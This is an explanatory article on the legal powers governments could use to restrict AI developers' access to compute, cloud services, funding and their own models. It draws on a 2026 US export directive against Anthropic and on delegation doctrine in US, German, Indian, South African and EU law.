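# Powers to Restrict AI Developers: Designation Criteria and Limits on Compute and Funding

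## What does it mean to restrict an AI developer?

A government restricts an AI developer when it uses legal power to cut a company that builds AI models off from chips, money, customers or the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could have access to its Fable and Mythos models, as Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching the models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to re-evaluate, as Lau, Frame and Lennett reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

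Restricting an AI developer often begins with a designation, an official decision that a named organisation falls in a legal category that carries restrictions or duties. The official who makes the decision uses a delegated power, which is authority a legislature has given to a minister, agency or other body to make rules or decisions. Legislatures vary widely in how much guidance they give on using such a power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, gives fairly detailed guidance. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. A Commerce Department official could raise but not lower the bill's thresholds, the fixed values above which its duties apply, and so could release developers from the law but not extend it to smaller ones. The official would have to aim to cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and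 to take account of cheaper training, better hardware and inflation.

Compute means the computing resources, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model is measured by the total used over its whole training rather than by the speed of the machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as 990 trillion operations a second and assumes that training achieves about 30 per cent of that. At this rate, reaching the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 of these chips about 39 days. Only a frontier developer, meaning an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose models, works on that scale.

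### What a state can cut off

| Resource | Who controls it | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and a few other designers, the factories that make the chips, and then whoever buys them | Require a licence for the sale or export |
| Cloud services | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Forbid them to serve the developer |
| Data-centre power | Electricity companies, grid operators and permit authorities | Refuse a connection or a permit |
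| Investment | Shareholders, funds, lenders, and cloud companies that take stakes in developers | Forbid the deal or attach conditions |
| Grants | Research funders and public computing programmes | Exclude the developer |
| Public contracts | Ministries, armed forces and their suppliers | Stop buying, or bar suppliers from using the product |
| The developer's own model | The developer, unless it has published the model | Order the developer to suspend or limit it |

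The state can itself withhold only grants, contracts and some permits from an AI developer. To restrict nearly everything else, it has to order another private company to stop dealing with the developer, or give orders to the developer directly.

Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so the obvious way to restrict them is to give orders to those companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud companies to airlines, which must check who their passengers are and refuse to board some of them. A cloud company already has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware, and it could refuse service to a developer that breaks the rules. This works least well when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm. Google, for example, rents out data centres and also trains its own models, so there is no separate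 supplier to order to cut it off. For this reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* says any rules should also cover a company's internal use of its own chips.

These cuts also differ in how soon they take effect. A developer that can't get new chips struggles to train its next model, but its existing models keep working. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A cut in cloud services does more immediate damage, since serving millions of users takes far more hardware than running one copy. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload consisted of running models, not training them. An official who cuts cloud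 services only to stop a risky training run could therefore also interrupt service to the company's paying customers. An order against the model itself, like the one in June, stops the current product but lets the developer use its chips for the next one.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Most later writers take the case for restricting AI developers mainly through compute from the 2024 work by Sastry and colleagues. Several of its contributors, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover. They start from the claim that a state would find AI's other inputs, chiefly data, algorithms and skilled people, harder to control than compute.

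Compute is detectable because large clusters use so much power that they need permits, cooling and a grid connection that are difficult to hide. In 2024, a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips drew more than 25 megawatts. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user from it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. By contrast, anyone can use a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Finally, compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.

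Lastly, few companies supply advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines built by one Dutch company, ASML. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Belfield therefore proposes that governments could let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight.

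This describes how well a state can find and withhold hardware, more than how well it can tell what the hardware is doing. Satellites can identify data centres, but most large ones run ordinary business software and look much like AI data centres from above. The advantage of controlling hardware may also be shrinking. Barnett finds that both the chip supply and the chips themselves are still highly concentrated in 2026, but reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, which would still require an industrial-scale effort. At the fastest rate, it would take under 3 × 10²², which three dozen H100s could complete in a month.

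How much this matters depends on which risk the state wants to reduce. Sastry and colleagues expected the cost of any fixed level of ability to fall while the cost of staying at the frontier rose, so the leading developers would still need huge clusters. Limiting compute remains a good way to restrict those developers. It becomes less effective each year at controlling a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, and Barnett thinks it would fail altogether once a single consumer chip was enough. When a state restricts a named frontier developer, the first risk is usually the relevant one, because the company cannot stay at the frontier with three dozen chips, even if someone else can use that many to copy its old work.

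The same properties make control over compute easy to misuse. Sastry and colleagues call cutting off access "a blunt instrument" and warn that control over chips could concentrate power in the state, or in companies that capture the regulator. They want the statute itself to limit the kinds of control officials could use and the organisations they could target. They also want procedures such as judicial review and public reporting.

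### A test, a list or an order

A legislature can grant the power to restrict AI developers in three legal forms. A general test describes a kind of developer and applies to anyone who meets the description. A list of names applies only to the organisations on it. A temporary order tells one developer to stop or limit something for a set period. For example, an order could require a company that is halfway through training a model on 40,000 chips rented from a cloud provider to pause the training.

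Under a general test, Larkfield can work out for itself whether the law applies. If the law restricts any developer whose training exceeds a certain amount of compute, the company can stay below the threshold or accept the consequences, and no official has to single it out. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish tests that look at the model, its use, or the company behind it. They prefer to look at the company, which a law could identify by its annual spending on AI research, partly because training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do since the 2024 release of OpenAI's o1, which performs better when it has more time to think about a question. They also point out that measuring compute takes more judgment than it appears to. If one of Larkfield's training runs crashes and has to restart from an earlier point, somebody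 must decide whether the repeated work counts twice, and that decision may determine whether Larkfield falls under the law.

Now suppose an agency puts Larkfield on a list of developers that cloud companies may serve only under licence. The US Entity List, which the Commerce Department keeps for exports, works roughly this way. The cloud provider can comply by checking a name, without measuring anything. The rule is harder on Larkfield, which may be listed when a competitor that trains larger models is not, and which cannot get off the list by shrinking its next training run. Removal takes a new decision, often by the agency that listed it. Lists can also grant access. When Commerce first eased its restrictions on Anthropic, on 26 June, it let the company supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)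 reported.

A temporary order would restrict Larkfield in another way. If a tester found that its current model could break into power stations, a minister might suspend that model while the company repaired it. Larkfield would keep its chips, its investors and its other products. Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow the US Secretary of Homeland Security to order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The FRONTIER Act combines two of the forms in one law. General tests decide who has to publish safety plans and undergo audits. A separate section, which Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend one developer's model in the face of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse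 after 45 days.

The June directive is hard to classify. It was most likely an is-informed letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs an export licence, without issuing a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards public restrictions. The letter singled out one developer, as an emergency order does, but it was sent privately, whereas a list is public. The department itself decided to end it.

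### What "arbitrary" can mean

People who object to a restriction tend to call it arbitrary, and they can mean at least five different things.

1. There is no standard. The legislature lets a minister restrict "any AI developer" and gives no guidance on which. Larkfield's complaint is then against the law, and it stands even if the minister chose sensibly.
2. The standard is too vague to follow. The law covers developers that pose "unacceptable risks", and neither Larkfield nor a judge can tell what would make a risk acceptable.
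3. The decision lacks evidence. The law clearly covers models that can break into power stations, but nobody has shown that Larkfield's model can.
4. The treatment is unequal. Larkfield's model can do it, and so can three others that the minister has left alone.
5. The motive is hidden. The minister talks about power stations but is really punishing Larkfield for refusing a government contract.

Better drafting can supply a missing standard and remove much of the vagueness, though seldom all of it. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk partly in numbers, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, but the risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and reasonable people will disagree about what qualifies. Drafting does much less to solve problems of evidence, unequal treatment or motive, which depend on how the official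 later uses the power. Even a general test does not rule out problems of unequal treatment or motive, because a legislature can choose numbers that only one company meets.

In June, Anthropic objected mostly to the evidence and to unequal treatment. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It added that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a bypass.

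There are reasonable arguments for the government's decision. The government may have valid reasons based on intelligence that it cannot publish or even show to the company. A regulator responding to a new danger also has to restrict some developer first, and that developer will always look singled out. The government followed little procedure, but perhaps as much as the law requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). None of this answers Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5, which outsiders could check if they knew what the government had seen.

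In February, the Department of War (the US defence department) had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and some observers wondered whether the June letter was motivated by the same dispute. Just Security reported that speculation without endorsing it, and suggested that Commerce could end it by publishing what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other developers' models had the same weakness.

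## How much guidance must a US law give the agency that decides?

A US law must state the agency's aim and the limits of its power, and courts have rarely required more. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may not transfer it but may let officials decide how to apply its laws. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that a delegation is valid if Congress lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. It upheld a law that let the President adjust customs duties to equalize production costs at home and abroad.

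The current version of the test comes from the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Judges look for the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority, and ask whether a court or a member of the public could tell if the agency had kept to them. Congress must give more guidance when it grants a wider power. It can give very little when it asks an agency to define a "country elevator" (a type of grain store), but must give much more when the agency's decisions will affect the whole economy. A power to cut any AI developer off from chips and money is much closer to the second case.

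### The two laws that failed

The Supreme Court has struck down delegations for lack of guidance only twice, both in 1935 and both under the National Industrial Recovery Act, an early New Deal law. One section of the Act let the President ban interstate shipments of "hot oil", which producers had pumped or taken from storage beyond their state's limits. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court looked in that section for a policy on when to impose the ban, a standard for the President to apply, and a fact the President had to find first. It found none of these, although anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for six months.

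The Act did open with a declaration of policy, but its aims conflicted. It favoured both the fullest possible use of industrial capacity and the conservation of natural resources, so a President could have cited it to justify either banning hot oil or leaving it alone. A preamble that committed the government to both AI safety and American leadership in AI would have the same weakness.

The other case, *Schechter Poultry*, concerned a power to approve "codes of fair competition" for any trade. New York slaughterhouse operators, convicted under the Live Poultry Code, argued that Congress had set no standards for such codes, and the Court agreed. Keane (2025), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright*, points out that the law did prohibit codes that permitted monopolies or oppressed small businesses. Keane concludes that the Court expected much more from Congress in 1935 than it does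 now, and the laws it has accepted since then strongly support that conclusion.

### What has been enough since 1935

The Court has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates, usually because the rest of the statute gave those phrases a narrower meaning. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", reading "requisite" to mean no stricter and no looser than necessary. It also held that an agency cannot rescue an unguided law by promising to use only part of its power, so a law that gave an agency unlimited power over AI companies could not be saved by the agency publishing sensible guidelines.

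The Supreme Court's *Gundy v. United States* (2019) shows that judges may look beyond a provision's words to find a limit on the discretion it gives. Congress had created a national register of sex offenders and let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of the registration rules to people convicted before the law passed. Read alone, those words would let the Attorney General register all of them or none. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, used the law's purpose and history to read the provision as an order to register them all as soon as feasible, and concluded that this was enough guidance. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied in dissent that the provision never mentions feasibility. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the dissent, Gorsuch would let Congress delegate only in three situations: to fill in details after making the policy choice itself, to have officials find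 the facts that trigger a rule, or to give discretion in areas where the President already has power, such as foreign affairs.

For a while this stricter approach seemed likely to win. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas had joined the dissent, and Justice Samuel Alito was willing to reconsider the old test in another case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had not taken part in *Gundy*, wrote a few months later in *Paul v. United States* that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration.

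In *Consumers' Research*, though, Roberts and Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion for a majority of six. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate for these payments and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) only to collect a "sufficient" amount. The challengers argued that a law raising money must set a numerical limit. Kagan answered that such a limit could be meaningless, since a $5 trillion cap would not really constrain the FCC. She found that "sufficient" did constrain it, because the FCC could not collect more than the programmes needed. Congress had also described whom the programmes should serve and what kind of service they should subsidise, which had to be essential, affordable and already used by most households.

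The same reasoning applies to compute thresholds. A law that lets an official restrict anyone who has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations sets a number but doesn't specify which of those developers to restrict or why. But the Supreme Court accepted Congress's description of universal service as an "evolving" level of service, because the criteria stayed fixed while the technology changed. A law that let an agency move its compute threshold for a stated reason should be safe on the same ground.

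Commentators disagree about how much the 2025 decision settled. The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* describes it as a strong reaffirmation of the old precedents. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that all three main opinions stressed that wider powers need more guidance, and thinks lower courts may build on this. The challengers had not asked the Court to adopt Gorsuch's *Gundy* test, so whether to adopt it technically remains an open question. But Kavanaugh defended the existing test in a separate opinion, and a fifth vote to replace it now seems unlikely.

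Kavanaugh added that the limits on delegation are even weaker in national security and foreign policy, and that delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot dismiss at will, may need a stricter test. No other justice joined that opinion. But if his view prevailed, Congress would run a greater legal risk by giving the power to an independent AI commission than by giving it to the Secretary of Commerce, even though people worried about political targeting would probably prefer the commission.

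### Clear words for large powers

Kavanaugh also thought a stricter test less necessary because courts now limit agencies in other ways, chiefly by how they read statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. A judge applying the doctrine decides whether Congress gave the agency the power, and need not decide whether Congress was allowed to give it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not authorise the agency to move the whole country away from coal. A year later, it held that the words "waive or modify" did not authorise the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt.

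*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) was a similar test of a President's emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an unusual foreign threat. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner, but six Supreme Court justices held that it does not authorize tariffs. They agreed that the statute's long list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties, and that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax.

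The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split three ways over the doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett applied it, and gave weight to the fact that no President had used the Act for tariffs in half a century. They rejected any exception for emergency statutes because "emergency powers", in the words of a 1952 opinion, "tend to kindle emergencies". Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough to decide the case. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs.

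No five justices have therefore agreed on whether the doctrine applies to emergency or national-security powers. Roberts relied heavily on the fact that only Congress can tax in peacetime, and left open how to treat other powers that touch foreign affairs. This leaves real doubt about orders that rest on older laws, such as the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic.

A new statute that names AI developers would remove most of the doubt, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, say that a scheme requiring government approval for AI models would need one. Two former FCC officials argued in Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) that such clarity may be politically impossible. They had helped negotiate the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and recalled that its ambiguities were essential to getting the votes. (The universal-service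 provision upheld in *Consumers' Research* comes from that Act.) They also wondered, with some irony, whether the doctrine was only a way to strike down Democratic policies. The tariff ruling is some evidence against that, although only three justices relied on the doctrine.

### Who decides what the words mean

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the practice by which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Suppose Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict "frontier developers" without defining the term, and the Secretary restricts Larkfield, which in this example only adapts models trained by other companies. Before 2024, a court might have accepted the Secretary's reading. Now the court would decide whether Larkfield is a frontier developer, and the Secretary's opinion might persuade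 the court but would not bind it.

Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term, and courts must respect that choice. Keane worries that judges will mistake careless drafting for such authorization, which would in effect restore the old deference. Congress can avoid this problem by drafting clearly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends considering a broad definition in the statute and a more detailed one in agency rules.

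Lawmakers can therefore choose how much to leave to the agency. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to define all the technical conditions under which a developer would have to report to the government. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let an agency change the compute threshold but kept a separate $100 million cost threshold in the statute. The California approach leaves less to argue about in court. But it becomes outdated more easily, because as compute gets cheaper, a dangerous model could fall below the $100 million threshold, which only the legislature could change.

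### Vague laws

Due process also forbids laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they prohibit, or that officials can enforce them however they like. Pildes (2019), in *Vagueness Doctrine, Delegation Doctrine, and Justice Gorsuch's Opinion Today*, observes that this rule and the limit on delegation raise essentially the same issue, whether Congress wrote a specific enough law. But the two rules draw support from different judges. Four days after *Gundy*, Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion striking down a criminal law as too vague, joined by the same four justices who had upheld the delegation in *Gundy*. A developer unlikely to win on delegation may therefore do better by arguing that the law is too vague.

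This argument is strongest against a criminal ban, such as a law making it a crime to train a "dangerous" model. Courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice and ask the regulator what a rule means. The argument is weaker still when the law doesn't restrict a developer until an official sends it an order. Larkfield might have been unable to predict the order, but once it arrives, Larkfield knows exactly what it has to stop doing.

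### Can a private auditor trigger a restriction?

Few officials can judge for themselves whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a legislature might license private auditors to do it. A law might then require cloud companies to stop serving Larkfield as soon as a licensed auditor reports that its model has failed a safety test. This raises a separate problem because the federal government may not give unsupervised public power to a private body, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains.

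The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where the largest coal producers could in effect set the hours and wages of their smaller competitors. The Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form". Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers could only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in 1940. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court applied the same rule to the private company that runs the telephone fund, because its estimates have no effect until the FCC approves them. The challengers complained that the FCC approved nearly everything, but the Court replied that the test is whether the agency's approval is required, however often the agency gives it.

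The auditor scheme has no such step, since the report itself cuts Larkfield off. Adding an appeal to the Commerce Department might not be enough. Two appeals courts have disagreed about this in cases on horse racing, where a private authority investigates and punishes doping and the Federal Trade Commission can review its penalties afterwards. The Fifth Circuit found this arrangement unconstitutional, partly because a penalty takes effect at once unless someone pauses it. The Sixth Circuit upheld it because the commission can both review penalties and write rules that restrict the authority. Both disputes were pending at the Supreme Court in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

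A drafter can avoid the dispute by making the auditor's report a recommendation, with no restriction until the Secretary adopts it. In an emergency the Secretary could do that within hours. This arrangement would probably satisfy the courts, but it might give Larkfield little protection if the Secretary signed every report unread. The law would also need to keep auditors financially independent of Larkfield's competitors, because the conflict of interest most troubled the Court in *Carter Coal*.

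### Three drafts of the same power

Suppose Congress wants to let the Secretary of Commerce restrict "any AI organisation". It could write the power in at least three ways.

1. No standard: "The Secretary may restrict any AI organisation's access to computing resources or investment."
2. A stated purpose: the same sentence, followed by "in order to protect national security and public safety".
3. A purpose with factors and findings: the second draft, but the Secretary may act only after finding in writing that the organisation has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, that the model could help someone kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and that no milder measure would deal with the danger. The Secretary must consider test results, the organisation's safeguards and the effect on its customers. The Secretary may change the compute figure by rule as training becomes more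 efficient. The law lists the permitted restrictions, such as an order to cloud companies to stop serving the organisation.

| Doctrine | No standard | Stated purpose | Factors and findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Almost certainly fails | Uncertain, more likely passes | Passes |
| Major questions | Probably passes for chips, cloud services and investment | Same | Passes for every restriction on the list |
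| *Loper Bright* | Judges decide who is an "AI organisation" | Judges also decide what "public safety" covers | The Secretary sets the compute figure; judges interpret the rest |
| Vagueness | Open to attack, less so once an order names the developer | Same, and the purpose helps little | Compute test is clear; the casualty test needs published methods |
| Private nondelegation | Fails if the Secretary lets auditors decide | Same | Passes if the Secretary makes the findings |

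Like the law struck down in *Panama Refining*, the first draft states no policy, sets no standard and requires no finding. A court could try to save it through interpretation, as Kagan did with the law in *Gundy*, but would have no surrounding text to work with. The draft does fairly well under the major questions doctrine because it expressly lets the Secretary restrict AI organisations, so nobody can claim that Congress hid the power in an obscure phrase. A drafter who worries only about that doctrine might write the power as broadly as possible and so make the delegation problem worse.

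The second draft is the hardest to judge. "Public safety" is no vaguer than "public interest", which the Court has accepted many times. But those earlier statutes had more detail around the phrase, and this power could close down a whole industry. The mention of national security would help, particularly with Kavanaugh, and the government would argue that models available abroad are a matter of foreign affairs. The government's case would be weaker if it restricted Larkfield for a purely domestic reason. Judges would also have to decide whether "public safety" includes, say, election misinformation or mass unemployment, and Larkfield could not know the answer until they did.

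The third draft would probably survive even Gorsuch's test, because Congress has made the main policy choice and left the Secretary to find facts and adjust a number. The required findings limit the Secretary more than the factors do. The telephone law said that the FCC "shall consider" its criteria, and Gorsuch complained in 2025 that the agency could trade them off against each other. The majority upheld the law by reading each criterion as mandatory. If Congress wants every condition to bind, it should write "only if" rather than rely on judges to read "consider" as mandatory.

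Even the third draft leaves weak evidence, unequal treatment and hidden motives for a court to deal with when it reviews a particular order.

### Should courts demand more?

Those who want stricter limits on delegation care most about accountability. If Congress writes "protect public safety" and leaves the rest to the Secretary, its members can take credit for acting and blame the Secretary for the results. Keane adds that judges who search for a hidden principle to save a statute are doing Congress's work, and that they should strike the law down instead. Guidance in the statute matters more when the power falls on named companies, because a restricted developer can't show that an official broke the rules if the law sets none.

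The opposing argument is that Congress cannot foresee what it will need to regulate. Brookings quotes Kagan's dissent in *West Virginia*, where she wrote that Congress gives experts broad powers because it "knows what it doesn't and can't know". This applies especially to AI, because a compute threshold can become outdated faster than Congress can amend it. Kagan also warned in *Gundy* that if the delegation in that case was unconstitutional, most of government would be too.

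The case for flexibility is strong for thresholds and test methods, which change quickly, but weaker for leaving the purpose or the findings out of the statute. Congress can decide today that it wants to prevent mass casualties, and that goal is unlikely to go out of date. A broad delegation also may not be fast. Mark and Scher warn that rulemaking procedures could be too slow for AI, and a vaguer statute would not shorten them.

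## What do courts outside the United States require?

Courts in Germany, India and South Africa have struck down laws for giving officials too little guidance. The US Supreme Court has not done so since 1935. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so they focus on how ministers use it. A restricted AI developer would therefore challenge the statute itself in some countries and the order restricting the company in others.

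The differences are easiest to see with one example. Suppose a legislature passes this clause:

> The Minister may order any supplier of computing services to stop serving a named AI developer, if the Minister considers this expedient for national security or public safety.

The Minister uses the clause against Larkfield, whose model could hack into power stations, but spares three competitors whose models can do the same. Larkfield learns of the order when its cloud provider cuts off its access.

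### Guidance in the statute

Article 80(1) of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) lets parliament authorise ministers to issue regulations, but the statute must specify the content, purpose and scope of the power. The Council was writing sixteen years after the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Southwest State* judgment of 1951 that a delegation is too vague under Article 80 if nobody can foresee in which cases the government will use it, with what aim, and what its regulations might contain. The Minister's clause specifies a purpose and a measure, but no developer could foresee when the Minister would act, since almost anything about AI can affect public safety.

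Article 80 covers only regulations, which apply generally, while an order against Larkfield alone is an individual decision. But German courts reach a similar result for individual decisions, because the rule of law and the basic rights require a statute to be definite enough to guide the officials who interfere with those rights. So the Minister gains little by naming one company instead of making a rule. Parliament would also have trouble naming Larkfield in the statute, because Article 19(1) requires a law that restricts a basic right to apply generally and not to a single case.

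The Constitutional Court has added that parliament must itself decide whatever is essential to the exercise of basic rights. The most useful example for AI is the *Kalkar* judgment of 1978, about a permit for a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. A lower court doubted that the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 gave enough guidance for such a risky technology. The Constitutional Court agreed that only parliament could choose for or against nuclear power, but found that it had done so in the Act. Parliament could leave the detail to officials, who had to demand the precautions that the current "state of science and technology" made necessary. The judges thought this open wording protected people better than fixed safety rules, which would go out of date.

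A government could make the same argument for an open-ended AI law, with some force. But the nuclear law held officials to a standard outside their own judgment, which the word "expedient" does not do. A better clause could refer to the state of science, as the nuclear law did, although there are fewer settled methods for testing AI models than for testing reactors.

An Indian case is closer still to a blacklist of AI developers, because it concerned a power to add to a list. In the Supreme Court of India's *Hamdard Dawakhana v Union of India* (1959), makers of traditional medicines challenged a 1954 law that banned advertisements for cures of certain conditions. Parliament wanted to stop people from treating themselves for serious diseases. The law named some conditions and let the government add "any other disease or condition" by rule.

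The government argued that this was only conditional legislation, in which a legislature completes the law and officials decide when or where it takes effect. The judges disagreed, because the officials were deciding what the law would prohibit. They found that Parliament had set "no criteria, no standards" and no principle for choosing a disease. They struck out the words that let officials add diseases, along with the whole schedule of diseases the government had added, but left the rest of the ban in force. They also struck down a power to seize advertisements and other articles, because it lacked the safeguards that Parliament had written into similar laws, and ordered the government to return the goods it had seized.

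*Hamdard* was a harsh decision. The judges had identified the law's purpose and could have told the government to add only diseases that people should not treat themselves. Justice Kagan used similar reasoning to uphold the US sex-offender law in *Gundy*. Indian courts have since become more willing to find guidance in a statute's preamble and general scheme, so Larkfield could not count on the same result today.

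The Indian Parliament corrected the law in 1963. The government may now add a medical condition only if it needs timely treatment by a doctor or has no accepted remedy, and only after consulting a technical advisory board. A law that names five AI developers and lets a minister add "any other" could similarly describe what the added developers must have in common and require the minister to consult people who can check whether a developer fits that description.

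South Africa's Constitutional Court applied a similar rule to decisions about individuals in *Dawood v Minister of Home Affairs* (2000). Foreigners married to South Africans could wait in the country for an immigration decision only if they held a temporary permit, but the statute didn't say on what grounds officials could grant or refuse one. A refusal could separate a couple, which the court treated as a limit on their right to dignity. The government argued that officials had to respect the constitution anyway. Justice Kate O'Regan answered that busy officials have no time to work out the limits of constitutional rights, and that people who don't know which factors count can't tell whether to challenge a refusal. The court gave parliament two years to correct the law and required officials to grant permits in the meantime unless they had good cause to refuse.

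O'Regan left room for broad powers where the relevant factors are too many and varied to list in advance, where they are obvious, or where the decision-maker has special expertise. A government would argue that AI fits this description. The point about expertise would help a technical safety institute more than it would help a minister. Larkfield also has a weaker claim than a married couple, because a company has no human dignity to protect and would have to rely on its rights to property or fair administrative action.

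### What an EU agency may decide

EU law treats a delegation to the European Commission differently from a delegation to an agency. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend its "non-essential elements" through general rules. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and may let the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, revoke the power or block a rule. The Commission could probably update a compute threshold this way, but it could not decide that the EU should be able to cut developers off from compute.

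A 2012 judgment of the Court of Justice, *Parliament v Council*, gives some idea of what counts as essential. The Council had used an implementing power to adopt rules that let guards patrolling sea borders seize ships and take the people on board elsewhere. The court annulled the rules, partly because such measures interfere so much with basic rights that the legislature has to authorise them itself. Article 290 also covers only general rules, so the Commission would need a separate power to name Larkfield, like its power under the EU AI Act to designate individual models.

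The limits on agencies go back to *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. An Italian steel company challenged its bill. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could supervise against objective criteria. It could not delegate a wide discretion, because the private bodies would then be making economic policy in its place.

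The court applied this rule to a modern agency in a case about short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. After the financial crisis, Article 28 of an EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the court to annul the article. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013) reports that the court's adviser, Niilo Jääskinen, agreed with the UK about the result. He thought a power to intervene directly in national markets went beyond harmonising national laws, the regulation's legal basis. According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014), he also saw the case as a chance to weigh the benefits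 of independent agencies against the danger of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

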